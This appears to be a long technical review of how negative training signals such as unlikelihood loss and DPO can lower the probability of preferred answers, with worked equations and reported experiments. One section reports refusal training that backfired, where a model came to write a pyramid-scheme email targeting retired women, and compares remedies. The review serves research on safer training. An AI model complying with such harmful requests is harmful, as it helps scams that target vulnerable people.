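The unlikelihood loss automatically changes the logits less as the bad token becomes rarer. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, proves a general version of this. If the penalized tokens have a combined probability m and the loss is −log(1 − m), the absolute changes it makes to the logits sum to 2m, before scaling by the step size. Cutting a bad token's probability p from 1% to 0.1% thus takes about ten times as many steps as cutting it from 10% to 1%. If the loss is log p instead, both cuts take roughly the same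 number of steps.

The unlikelihood loss pushes less on a token as its probability falls, which protects the rest of the distribution but leaves rare errors almost uncorrected. A token with a 1% chance at every position has an 87% chance of appearing somewhere in a 200-token response, yet the gradient on its logit is only 0.01 at each position. The problem is worse when a harmful reply starts with a very unlikely token and the rest is predictable. The loss barely affects the first token but strongly reduces the probability of the later ones, so the model may still begin the reply and then stop partway or continue in an unintended way.

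Zhang used an unlikelihood loss while training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to turn sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. A program identified tokens that would make the description invalid, and the loss penalized them. After 10% of training, the penalty had raised the score on development data by 3.6 to 11.0 points. The advantage then shrank because ordinary training was already removing the same errors. With limited training data, ordinary training cut the probability of invalid tokens from 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of the run.

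Making rare outputs even rarer usually requires finding them first, as He and Glass did with their trigger search. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) similarly train a second sampler to find outputs that score badly, then reduce the probability of those outputs alongside standard reinforcement learning. They say that methods aimed at undesired outputs typically lower average performance, and report that theirs achieves a better trade-off than the alternatives they tested.

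### Where the ordinary training acts

Both 2019 methods include ordinary training but apply it in different places. Welleck and colleagues raise the correct token and lower the unwanted one in the same context, so the effects on the remaining tokens offset each other, as in the single-token DPO example. With one unwanted token and α = 1, the logits of the remaining tokens rise if the unwanted token's probability is above 0.5 and fall if it is below.

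In the malicious-reply experiment, the ordinary reply belongs to a different prompt, so the two pushes don't cancel in this way. The ordinary steps can restore the model's behaviour on typical dialogue, but they protect the alternatives to a malicious sentence only indirectly, through the parameters that all prompts share. The choice of λ and of the spared words therefore matters more.

### Which harmless tokens suffer under unlikelihood

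The unlikelihood penalty on a token grows with p, the probability the model assigns to it, and the loss increases without limit as p approaches 1. The strongest penalties therefore fall on predictable tokens, many of which are punctuation or grammar. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) objects to using unlikelihood indiscriminately on reasoning text for this reason, and warns that it can make a model unlearn basic conventions such as how to use punctuation.

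One approach is to apply the unlikelihood loss selectively. *Pivot-SD* (2026), a method for models that fill in masked text rather than writing from left to right, applies it only at chosen "pivot" tokens of a failed answer, so it doesn't penalize valid syntax and correct algebra elsewhere in the answer. This resembles sparing common words, but the choice depends on a token's place in the answer rather than on a fixed list.

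Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on correct solutions and used the unlikelihood loss to penalize 50,000 whole incorrect solutions, chosen because the model assigned them especially high probability. The weight on this loss was 0.0001. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, raising the weight to 0.0003 cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.4% to 26.7%. Accuracy was 30.2% at 0.0005, so the method is sensitive to the weight, but the damage doesn't increase steadily with it.

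Mu and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to gradients that can vanish or explode. But an explosion can't start at the logits, because Zhang's result limits the total change at one position to 2, the same limit as in ordinary training. The sensitivity more likely depends on which solutions are trained against. When a solution is already likely under the model, most of its tokens have a high p. At p = 0.9, the unlikelihood push is nine times as strong as the push from ordinary training on the same token, and it recurs over thousands of tokens, including those in correct steps.

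The same experiments include a control model trained on the same correct solutions without the negative loss. Adding the loss lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 26.2% to 25.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 38.8% to 37.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 29.0% with the loss and 28.4% without it, while the larger one scored 41.3% either way. With a very small weight, the negative loss therefore had little effect on final accuracy.

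### Unlikelihood in pretraining

The experiments so far mostly adjusted models that were already trained. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the unlikelihood loss while training models from scratch. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the training data. The model learned normally from segments that scored above a threshold and received the unlikelihood loss on the rest. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three goals, tested separately, were to avoid toxic language, avoid personal information and follow a style guide for Python code.

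The results varied widely by goal. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity, and the model resisted prompts written to provoke it better than any other in the comparison. But the same model did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, a standard test of language understanding, so part of its apparent safety might come from being a worse language model. When the goal was to avoid personal information, the model did not lose accuracy on this test, but the training helped only slightly, and the model resisted hostile prompts less well than any other in the comparison. For code, unlikelihood training reduced style violations only slightly and led to the lowest scores on programming problems.

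Unlikelihood training penalizes a token less when its probability is already low, which could explain part of this pattern. Names and phone numbers are hard to predict, so most of their tokens start with low probabilities and receive little penalty. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also compared unlikelihood with conditional training, which has no negative updates. Conditional training places a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, trains normally on all the text, and asks for "good" text when the model is used. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and roughly preserved performance on the passage test. In this setting, a model could learn from bad text without being trained directly against it. The models were very small, though, and the ranking may differ at larger scales.

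### What perplexity can miss

Most of the early evidence that negative updates are safe is based on perplexity, which can hide damage because it is an average. A small loss everywhere and a large loss in a few places can raise it by the same amount. The Ubuntu increase from 59.49 to 60.42 could mean that every word lost about 1.5% of its probability, or that one word in 150 lost 90%. The second case would resemble the damage to common words.

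Perplexity also measures predictions on text written by people, whereas a model in use continues its own text. Welleck and colleagues point out that two models with the same perplexity can generate very different text. In their results, two models with perplexities of 25.64 and 25.42 had repetition rates of 0.442 and 0.137 under greedy decoding.

Whether unlikelihood training appears to worsen perplexity also depends on the baseline. When Welleck and colleagues applied sequence-level unlikelihood training to GPT-2, a larger pretrained model, its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 20.75 to 18.49, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same text brought it down to 15.82. Some of the gap between the two methods may reflect less ordinary training, because half of the updates went to the unlikelihood loss.

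Benchmark averages can also be uninformative. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which models often still answer with "Madrid". They used unlikelihood training to penalize the original answer and added a term to keep the model's predictions on the non-negated questions unchanged.

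After training, the model changed its answer on 99.95% of negated test questions of the kind used in training, up from 58.1%. But the share of changed answers that were of the right type, such as a city for a question about capitals, fell from 99.7% to 54.0%. Multiplied together, these rates show that the model gave a new answer of the right type to 58% of the questions before training and 54% after. On five other sets of questions, the same calculation gives a modest gain, from 45% to 52%. The average over four general benchmarks barely changed, from 78.04 to 77.95.

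The penalty specified only which answer to avoid, so it didn't favour "Paris" over a word that isn't a city. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers kept every changed answer in the right category but made the model repeat a few answers. Yoon and colleagues did better with a loss that specifies a full target distribution, built from the model's own predictions, in which another answer is more probable than the original. With this loss, 96.6% of answers changed, and 99.9% of those were of the right type. The score for answer variety fell slightly, from 90.9 to 86.5, compared with 8.0 for ordinary fine-tuning.

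## Why the preferred answer can become less likely in direct preference optimization

An unlikelihood penalty specifies only an answer to avoid, while DPO also specifies one to favour. Even so, DPO often fails to make the favoured answer more likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both probabilities also fell sharply on test pairs, which the model hadn't trained on.

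### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO starts from a standard reinforcement learning problem: find the model with the highest average reward r(x, y), minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The constant β sets how costly it is to move away from the reference. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the problem has an exact solution:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

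Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But in the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of preferences, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, could therefore train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

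Call the preferred response y⁺ and the dispreferred one y⁻. The margin M measures how far training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities:

M = log [p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(βM), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

−β σ(−βM) × [∇ log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log p(y⁻ | x)]

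A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes y⁺ up and y⁻ down with equal weight. The weight, β σ(−βM), shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, a common choice, it is 0.05 at the start, 0.027 when M = 10 and 0.0002 when M = 60. At M = 10, the ratio between the two probabilities has grown about 22,000-fold, but the weight is still more than half its starting value. Because the weight depends only on the margin, it does not increase when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response becomes less likely by at least the same factor.

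### A loss that fixes only a difference

If training lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount, neither M nor the loss changes. The table shows the earlier example of a preference pair as outcome 2, along with two other outcomes of training, again with β = 0.1.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| Outcome 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.616 |
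| Outcome 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.616 |
| Outcome 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.9989 | 0.616 |

The three outcomes have the same loss because the ratio is 10 in each. They would also score the same on the measure of success in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, which is how often training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other.

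This freedom comes from having few comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimal distribution when every possible response has some chance of appearing in a comparison. The comparisons then determine the differences between all the responses' log-probabilities, and because probabilities sum to one, those differences determine every probability. A preference dataset typically has one pair of responses per prompt, so the loss leaves nearly the whole distribution undetermined.

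*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that a training step raises a response's probability if the response wins comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if the response wins less often. This could explain why a response that wins some comparisons and loses others becomes less likely. But a preferred response that appears in only one pair has won its only comparison, so a drop in its probability needs another explanation.

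### One-token answers with free logits

Suppose both responses are single tokens and training can adjust every logit separately. As in the earlier five-token example, a DPO step then raises the preferred token's logit by some amount s, lowers the dispreferred token's by s and leaves the rest alone. The numerator in the preferred token's softmax grows by a factor of exp(s), while the denominator grows by less than that, so the preferred token always gains. For small s, its log-probability rises by

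s × (1 − p(y⁺) + p(y⁻))

which is positive as long as p(y⁺) is below one.

Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token never loses probability while a model with a fixed hidden embedding trains on one such pair. They argue that the squeezing effect therefore can't fully explain displacement, because Ren and Sutherland proved it in the same setting. The argument is sound for one-token answers, but squeezing could still contribute in long responses, where the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts and only partly cancel.

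A real language model computes every token's logit from the same hidden embedding. When training changes that embedding, all the logits change together, and the preferred token's logit can go down.

### A two-dimensional example

Consider a vocabulary of three tokens with fixed two-dimensional unembeddings. The model should prefer "No" to "Never", and its hidden embedding is (1, −10). The gradient of the log-probability gap with respect to the hidden embedding is the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", or (1, 0) − (2, 0.5) = (−1, −0.5). A gradient step with step size 1 moves the hidden embedding to (0, −10.5).

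| Token | Unembedding | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Never | (2, 0.5) | −3 | −5.25 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" grows from 4 to 5.25, so the preference loss falls. But the probability of "No" drops by 0.37, all of which goes to "Yes".

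The first coordinate separates "No" and "Never" from "Yes", and "Never" lies further along it than "No". To make "Never" less likely, the step moves the hidden embedding back along that coordinate, which also makes "No" less likely and "Yes" more likely. "Never" had a probability of only 0.016, so the step could lower it only slightly.

This result depends on keeping the unembeddings fixed. If they were trained too, the step would also push the unembedding of "No" in the direction of the hidden embedding. Because the hidden embedding is very long in this example, "No" would become more likely. Whether this happens depends on the relative lengths of the vectors. Multiplying every unembedding by 4 and dividing the hidden embedding by 4 leaves all the logits and probabilities unchanged, but a small step then makes "No" less likely even when everything is trained.

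### The theorems for one-token answers

Razin and colleagues analyse the general case with a simplification called the unconstrained features model. It treats the hidden embedding of every context, along with the unembeddings, as parameters that training can change directly. In a real network, many contexts share the weights that produce their hidden embeddings, so the simplification leaves out part of how contexts influence one another. The analysis also assumes very small training steps.

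Write W⁺, W⁻ and W_z for the unembeddings of the preferred token, the dispreferred token and any other token z, and h for the hidden embedding. Angle brackets denote an inner product and ‖·‖ the length of a vector. For a single pair of one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of the preferred token changes at the rate

c × [m − (1 − p(y⁺) + p(y⁻)) × ⟨W⁺, W⁻⟩ − Σ p(z) × ⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩]

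where c is the positive weight from the DPO gradient, the sum covers all other tokens, and m collects the terms that can't be negative:

m = (1 − p(y⁺)) ‖W⁺‖² + p(y⁻) ‖W⁻‖² + (1 − p(y⁺) + p(y⁻)) ‖h‖²

The preferred token can therefore become less likely when the two unembeddings in the pair are similar, or when likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction W⁺ − W⁻. In the two-dimensional example, m is 0.20 without the ‖h‖² term, which applies only when the unembeddings are trained. The similarity of "No" and "Never" subtracts 0.30 and the position of "Yes" subtracts another 0.12, so the total is negative.

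A companion theorem covers where the probability goes. Up to a constant that is the same for every other token, the log-probability of token z changes at the rate

c × ⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩

The tokens that gain most are those best aligned with the difference between the two unembeddings, and they needn't resemble the preferred token. Razin and colleagues split this difference into a part along the preferred token's unembedding, W⁺, and a part at right angles to it. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along W⁺ had a length of 0.16 and the right-angled part 3.14, so almost all the update to the hidden embedding went in a direction unrelated to "No". The right-angled part was also longer in the other five combinations of model and token pair, but by much less. For "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, the lengths were 0.67 and 0.71.

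Razin and colleagues explain why probability moves to a token with the opposite meaning by pointing out that unembeddings tend to encode meaning as directions. Subtracting the vectors for two similar answers removes much of what the answers share, which may be what the developer wanted to keep.

### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and each answer was one token. They briefly trained each model with SFT on 1,000 such prompts, then with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. For each pair of answers, they did ten runs, each with a randomly chosen prompt, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step. At least five runs per pair remained.

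| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
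| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the two answers had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case or with a leading space. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the two answers were similar, as the theory predicts.

The table shows the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, not the change from start to finish, so the falls are less lasting than they appear. The preferred token's likelihood often rose steeply before it fell, and in some settings it recovered afterwards. In four of the six settings, the preferred token was more likely on average after 100 steps than before DPO. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the average gain was 0.84.

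The harmful gains could be brief too. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains in any run, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. The early steps may still matter in practice, because a training run on thousands of prompts uses each one only a few times.

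Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment without the SFT round, and the preferred token's probability still fell by 0.10 to 0.99. They also tried IPO, a related method that trains the gap towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. With IPO, the probability fell by 0.25 or less in five of the six settings, but in OLMo-1B the probability of "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

### Gradient entanglement

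The theorems above concern one-token answers in a simplified model. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, start instead from an approximation that applies to responses of any length and to any network. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. After one small DPO step,

change in log p(y⁺) ≈ C × (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

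change in log p(y⁻) ≈ C × (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

where C is the learning rate times the DPO weight. The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ appears in both lines because a parameter change that lowers one response also affects the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C × ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so the gap grows whatever happens to the individual responses.

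Suppose ‖g⁺‖² = 4 and ‖g⁻‖² = 9. If the inner product is 2, the preferred response gains 2C and the dispreferred one loses 7C, as intended. If the inner product is 5, the preferred response loses C and the dispreferred one loses 4C. If the two lengths are swapped and the inner product is still 5, both responses gain, so training makes the dispreferred response more likely. This last case would matter most in safety training, which aims to suppress that response.

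The preferred response becomes less likely when the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient is larger. Yuan and colleagues often found that the dispreferred response's gradient was larger. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall together.

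The formulas describe what a training step does, but not why the gradients are aligned. To explain this, Yuan and colleagues studied pairs of answers that differ in a single token.

### What happens after the responses diverge

Suppose the response "Positive sentiment" is preferred to "Negative sentiment". The first word has the same context in both responses, so DPO makes "Positive" more likely, as it does when the logits are free parameters. DPO also pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". If the model treats these two contexts as similar, both pushes act largely on the same logits.

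The upward and downward pushes on a shared word needn't be equal, because the push on a word's own logit is proportional to one minus its probability. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The upward push is then 0.1 and the downward push 0.2, so "sentiment" becomes less likely in the preferred response. Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this, using an assumption from earlier work by Pal and colleagues that the model gives the shared words a higher probability after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one. In the preferred response, the probabilities of words before the difference then stay the same, the differing word becomes more likely, and every shared word after it becomes less likely.

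Suppose the step size is s, the two contexts share their logits completely, and "sentiment" has a single alternative. With the numbers above, a training step then lowers the log-probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" by about 0.02s. If "Positive" and "Negative" are equally likely, the same step raises the log-probability of "Positive" by s, so the preferred response becomes less likely only if it has more than 50 such shared words. Once the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.95 and "Negative" 0.05, the gain is only 0.10s, and more than five shared words are enough. The probability of a preferred response can therefore rise early in training and fall later, after the model has learned which word is preferred.

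Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response became more likely when it was the single word "Positive" and less likely when it was "Positive sentiment". Its probability fell further when the phrase continued with "based on my judgement". As expected, the gradients pointed in opposing directions for the words "positive" and "negative" and in nearly the same direction for some of the shared words.

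The formulas did not match the measurement on longer responses, where the preferred response became less likely even though the gradients were not aligned enough to predict this. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation, which holds only for small steps, was too loose. The mismatch may also have arisen because the formulas describe a step on one pair, while the model was training on many pairs that affected one another. The experiment supports the predicted order of the effects better than it supports the exact condition for a fall in likelihood.

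The probability of the preferred single word rose in this test but fell in the single-prompt experiments of Razin and colleagues. The two results are compatible. Yuan and colleagues' proof that a single preferred token becomes more likely assumes that the hidden embedding is frozen. Their GPT-2 experiment didn't freeze it, but changing the embedding doesn't necessarily lower the preferred token's probability. The models and prompts also differed, and Razin and colleagues reported the largest drop at any point in a run.

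### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues find that hidden embeddings matter as well as unembeddings. Let h⁺ₖ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of the preferred response, and h⁻ₖ the same for the dispreferred one. Their theorem for a single pair with different opening tokens adds a term to the earlier formula. The preferred response's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this term is:

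Σ αₖⱼ × ⟨h⁺ₖ, h⁻ⱼ⟩ − Σ α′ₖⱼ × ⟨h⁺ₖ, h⁺ⱼ⟩

The sums run over all pairs of positions k and j. Each coefficient, α or α′, compares the model's prediction errors at two positions and lies between −2 and 2. It reaches 2 when both positions have the same correct token and the model was certain of the same wrong token at both. The whole term equals ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁺‖² from the entanglement formulas, restricted to the unembedding parameters. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and this one identifies which of the model's vectors make the gradients overlap.

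Computing every coefficient for a large dataset would be cumbersome. Razin and colleagues found that on average more than 69% of them were positive across three models and two datasets, so they set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. If H⁺ is the sum of the preferred response's hidden embeddings and H⁻ the sum of the dispreferred one's,

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

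For example, if H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (6, 2), the score is 20 − 10 = 10. If H⁻ is instead (1, −3), at right angles to H⁺, the score is −10. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more alike, and it corresponds to a larger predicted fall in the preferred answer's probability. The score depends on the model as well as the text. Computing it requires one pass over the data and no training.

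To test it, Razin and colleagues scored pairs from a random sample of 5,000 in the UltraFeedback dataset. They picked five groups of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and those with the highest scores. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each group with DPO, repeating each run three times, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

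In every model tested, ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The probability of preferred responses fell steeply in the high-scoring groups and rose in the low-scoring ones. The result also held on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

Razin and colleagues repeated the test with two other measures of similarity. One was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. The other was edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Pal and colleagues had linked small edit distances to displacement, but neither measure predicted it in this test. The preferred responses became more likely in almost all the groups chosen with these measures. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers attribute displacement to similar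 pairs but measure similarity in different ways. The UltraFeedback test suggests that the choice of measure matters a great deal.

CHES may partly detect length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues observed that the dispreferred response was often longer in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. They didn't compare CHES with a ranking by length alone, so their test doesn't show how much the hidden embeddings add beyond length. In their later work on refusals, they used a version of the score that corrects for length.

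CHES also predicts only how far the preferred response's probability falls. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for which other responses become more likely, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they could not identify those responses in general. A high score is therefore a warning of displacement, which may be benign or catastrophic.

### Other pairs, model capacity and earlier fine-tuning

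According to Razin and colleagues, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) attributes displacement partly to training on many examples at once and to limited model capacity. The single-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without either, since an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to learn from one pair, though both factors could still contribute. The 2024 paper also found that methods that lower the probability of some responses generally outperform those that only raise the probability of good ones, so its account of displacement isn't an argument against negative updates.

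Razin and colleagues show how other pairs can add to the problem when all answers are single tokens. Take one prompt with the preferred answer "No", and another prompt whose pair doesn't include "No". The second pair's effect on "No" at the first prompt is proportional to

p(dispreferred answer of the second pair) − p(preferred answer of the second pair)

with both probabilities taken at the first prompt, times the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. That inner product was positive for every pair of prompts they checked. Suppose the second pair prefers "Sure" to "Perhaps", and the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 at the first prompt. The factor is −0.04, so training on the second pair slightly lowers "No". If the second pair instead prefers "Yes" to "No", there is a further −1 in the formula. With "No" at 0.8 and "Yes" at 0.1, the factor is then −1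 + 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.3. Directly conflicting pairs do more harm, but a large dataset can contain many of the milder kind.

Rafailov and colleagues attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) done before DPO. Their identity implies that the reference model's own outputs lose log-probability on average. But the preferred answer also became less likely in the single-prompt experiments without that round of SFT, so SFT isn't a necessary cause. It can still make the fall larger, and the faster decline that Ren and Sutherland saw after longer SFT suggests that it does.

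*3D-Properties* (2024) describes how the dispreferred response's likelihood tends to change much faster than the preferred one's during DPO training. DPO then gradually loses control over the preferred response's likelihood and mostly lowers the dispreferred one's, while responses unlike the training data become more likely.

The gradient formulas suggest why the preferred response can become less likely. DPO gives the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses the same weight, so any imbalance must come from the gradients themselves. The gradient of a preferred response that the model has learned well is small, because each token contributes less as its probability rises. The dispreferred response's gradient stays large as its tokens become unlikely, and only the shrinking of the shared weight limits the size of the update against it.

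## When the damage shows in refusals, reasoning and unrelated abilities

A fall in the probability of preferred answers matters to users only if the model then gives worse answers. In the clearest example, two models trained to refuse dangerous requests ended up refusing far fewer of them.

### Refusal training that lowered refusal rates

Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. After dropping 15 that lacked human-labelled responses, they trained on 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts, and kept the others for testing. They built the preference pairs separately for each model:

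1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the model itself.
2. Have a judge model label each response as a refusal or not.
3. If only one response is a refusal, mark it as preferred.
4. If both are refusals, or neither is, let a separate reward model choose.

Since the models already refused most of the requests, more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. One prompt was a request for an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme. In both responses, Llama declined in a sentence and offered to help with something else, but after DPO it wrote the email.

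On the training prompts, DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the test prompts dropped by similar amounts. At a batch size of 32, one pass over the data is only about 12 updates. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop, because every comparison between a refusal and a compliant answer favoured the refusal.

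Razin and colleagues see this as the "No" over "Never" effect on a larger scale. Two refusals of the same request are similar, so making one less likely also makes the other less likely, and compliant answers become more likely. But in one follow-up experiment, they trained the models on only the pairs with two refusals, then on only the pairs with two compliant answers, and refusal rates fell both times. If training simply moved probability away from the kind of answer in the pairs, the compliant pairs should have raised refusal rates. The theory predicts displacement for both kinds of pair, but it doesn't generally determine which answers become more likely, so it doesn't explain why refusals declined in both cases.

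The experiment is small, and its two models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that still reduced the training loss, which probably made the effect more visible. They found a similar drop with IPO, but they don't claim that refusal training generally backfires.

### Three ways to prevent the drop

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. One adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred responses. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for this term and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

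Another remedy was to train on "gold" responses from SORRY-Bench. Various other models wrote these responses, and people labelled them. Each gold pair consists of a refusal and a compliant answer.

The last remedy was to keep only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores, which are the pairs whose two responses have the least similar hidden embeddings in the model. The score was length-normalized, so it used averages of the hidden embeddings instead of sums.

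| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma-2B-IT | Same, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred responses became less likely in training with filtering and more likely with the SFT term. For Gemma-2B-IT, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 45.7 in the run that made the model safer and by 59.2 in the run that made it less safe. This measure is therefore a poor guide to whether refusal training has worked.

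The mix of pairs in the filtered dataset is a likely reason. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two responses of the same kind, so the filtered dataset probably contained many pairs in which DPO made compliance less likely. Any probability that the preferred refusal lost could then go to other refusals.

But the runs differed in more than the choice of pairs. The filtered dataset had only about 18 pairs, which fit into one batch, so one pass would be a single update. Less training could explain why refusal rates didn't fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would show how much of the benefit comes from selecting pairs by score. The gold runs also used one-fifth the learning rate of the others.

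Filtering also throws away data, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues that similar pairs may still contain useful comparisons. Its method, ComPO, keeps these pairs but doesn't apply a DPO-style loss to them. Instead, it makes small random changes to the model's parameters, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and combines the results into an update.

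### Mathematics, logic and factual questions

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, unlike most open-ended requests, so any probability that training takes away from that answer goes to wrong ones. Small losses also compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.98 solves about 82% of ten-step problems. If training lowers that probability to 0.95, the share falls to about 60%.

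This argument applies to results, but training changes how likely the model is to write particular text. A correct solution can be worded in many ways, so a model can become less likely to write one particular wording and still solve the problem just as often.

There is little direct evidence on how training against bad outputs affects reasoning. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, cites an experiment by Pollanen on a Llama model, in which reasoning ability on logic tasks fell as the preference margin rose, with a correlation of −0.91. Pollanen varied β, the DPO constant that controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. Changing β alters the whole update, including the training toward the preferred answer, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of training against the rejected answer.

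The matched runs by Mu and colleagues described earlier isolate the effect of the negative loss. It slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning, but it was an unlikelihood loss with a very small weight, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

Factual questions also tend to have few right answers, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that models that assigned a lower likelihood to preferred responses recalled facts less well. Their main score counts words shared with a reference answer, so a change in style alone could have lowered it. They also had GPT-4o grade the answers, and its grades were higher overall but followed the same trend. Because the models differed in training method and settings, the trend shows that the two declines occur together but not whether one causes the other.

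### Models that improve while preferred answers lose probability

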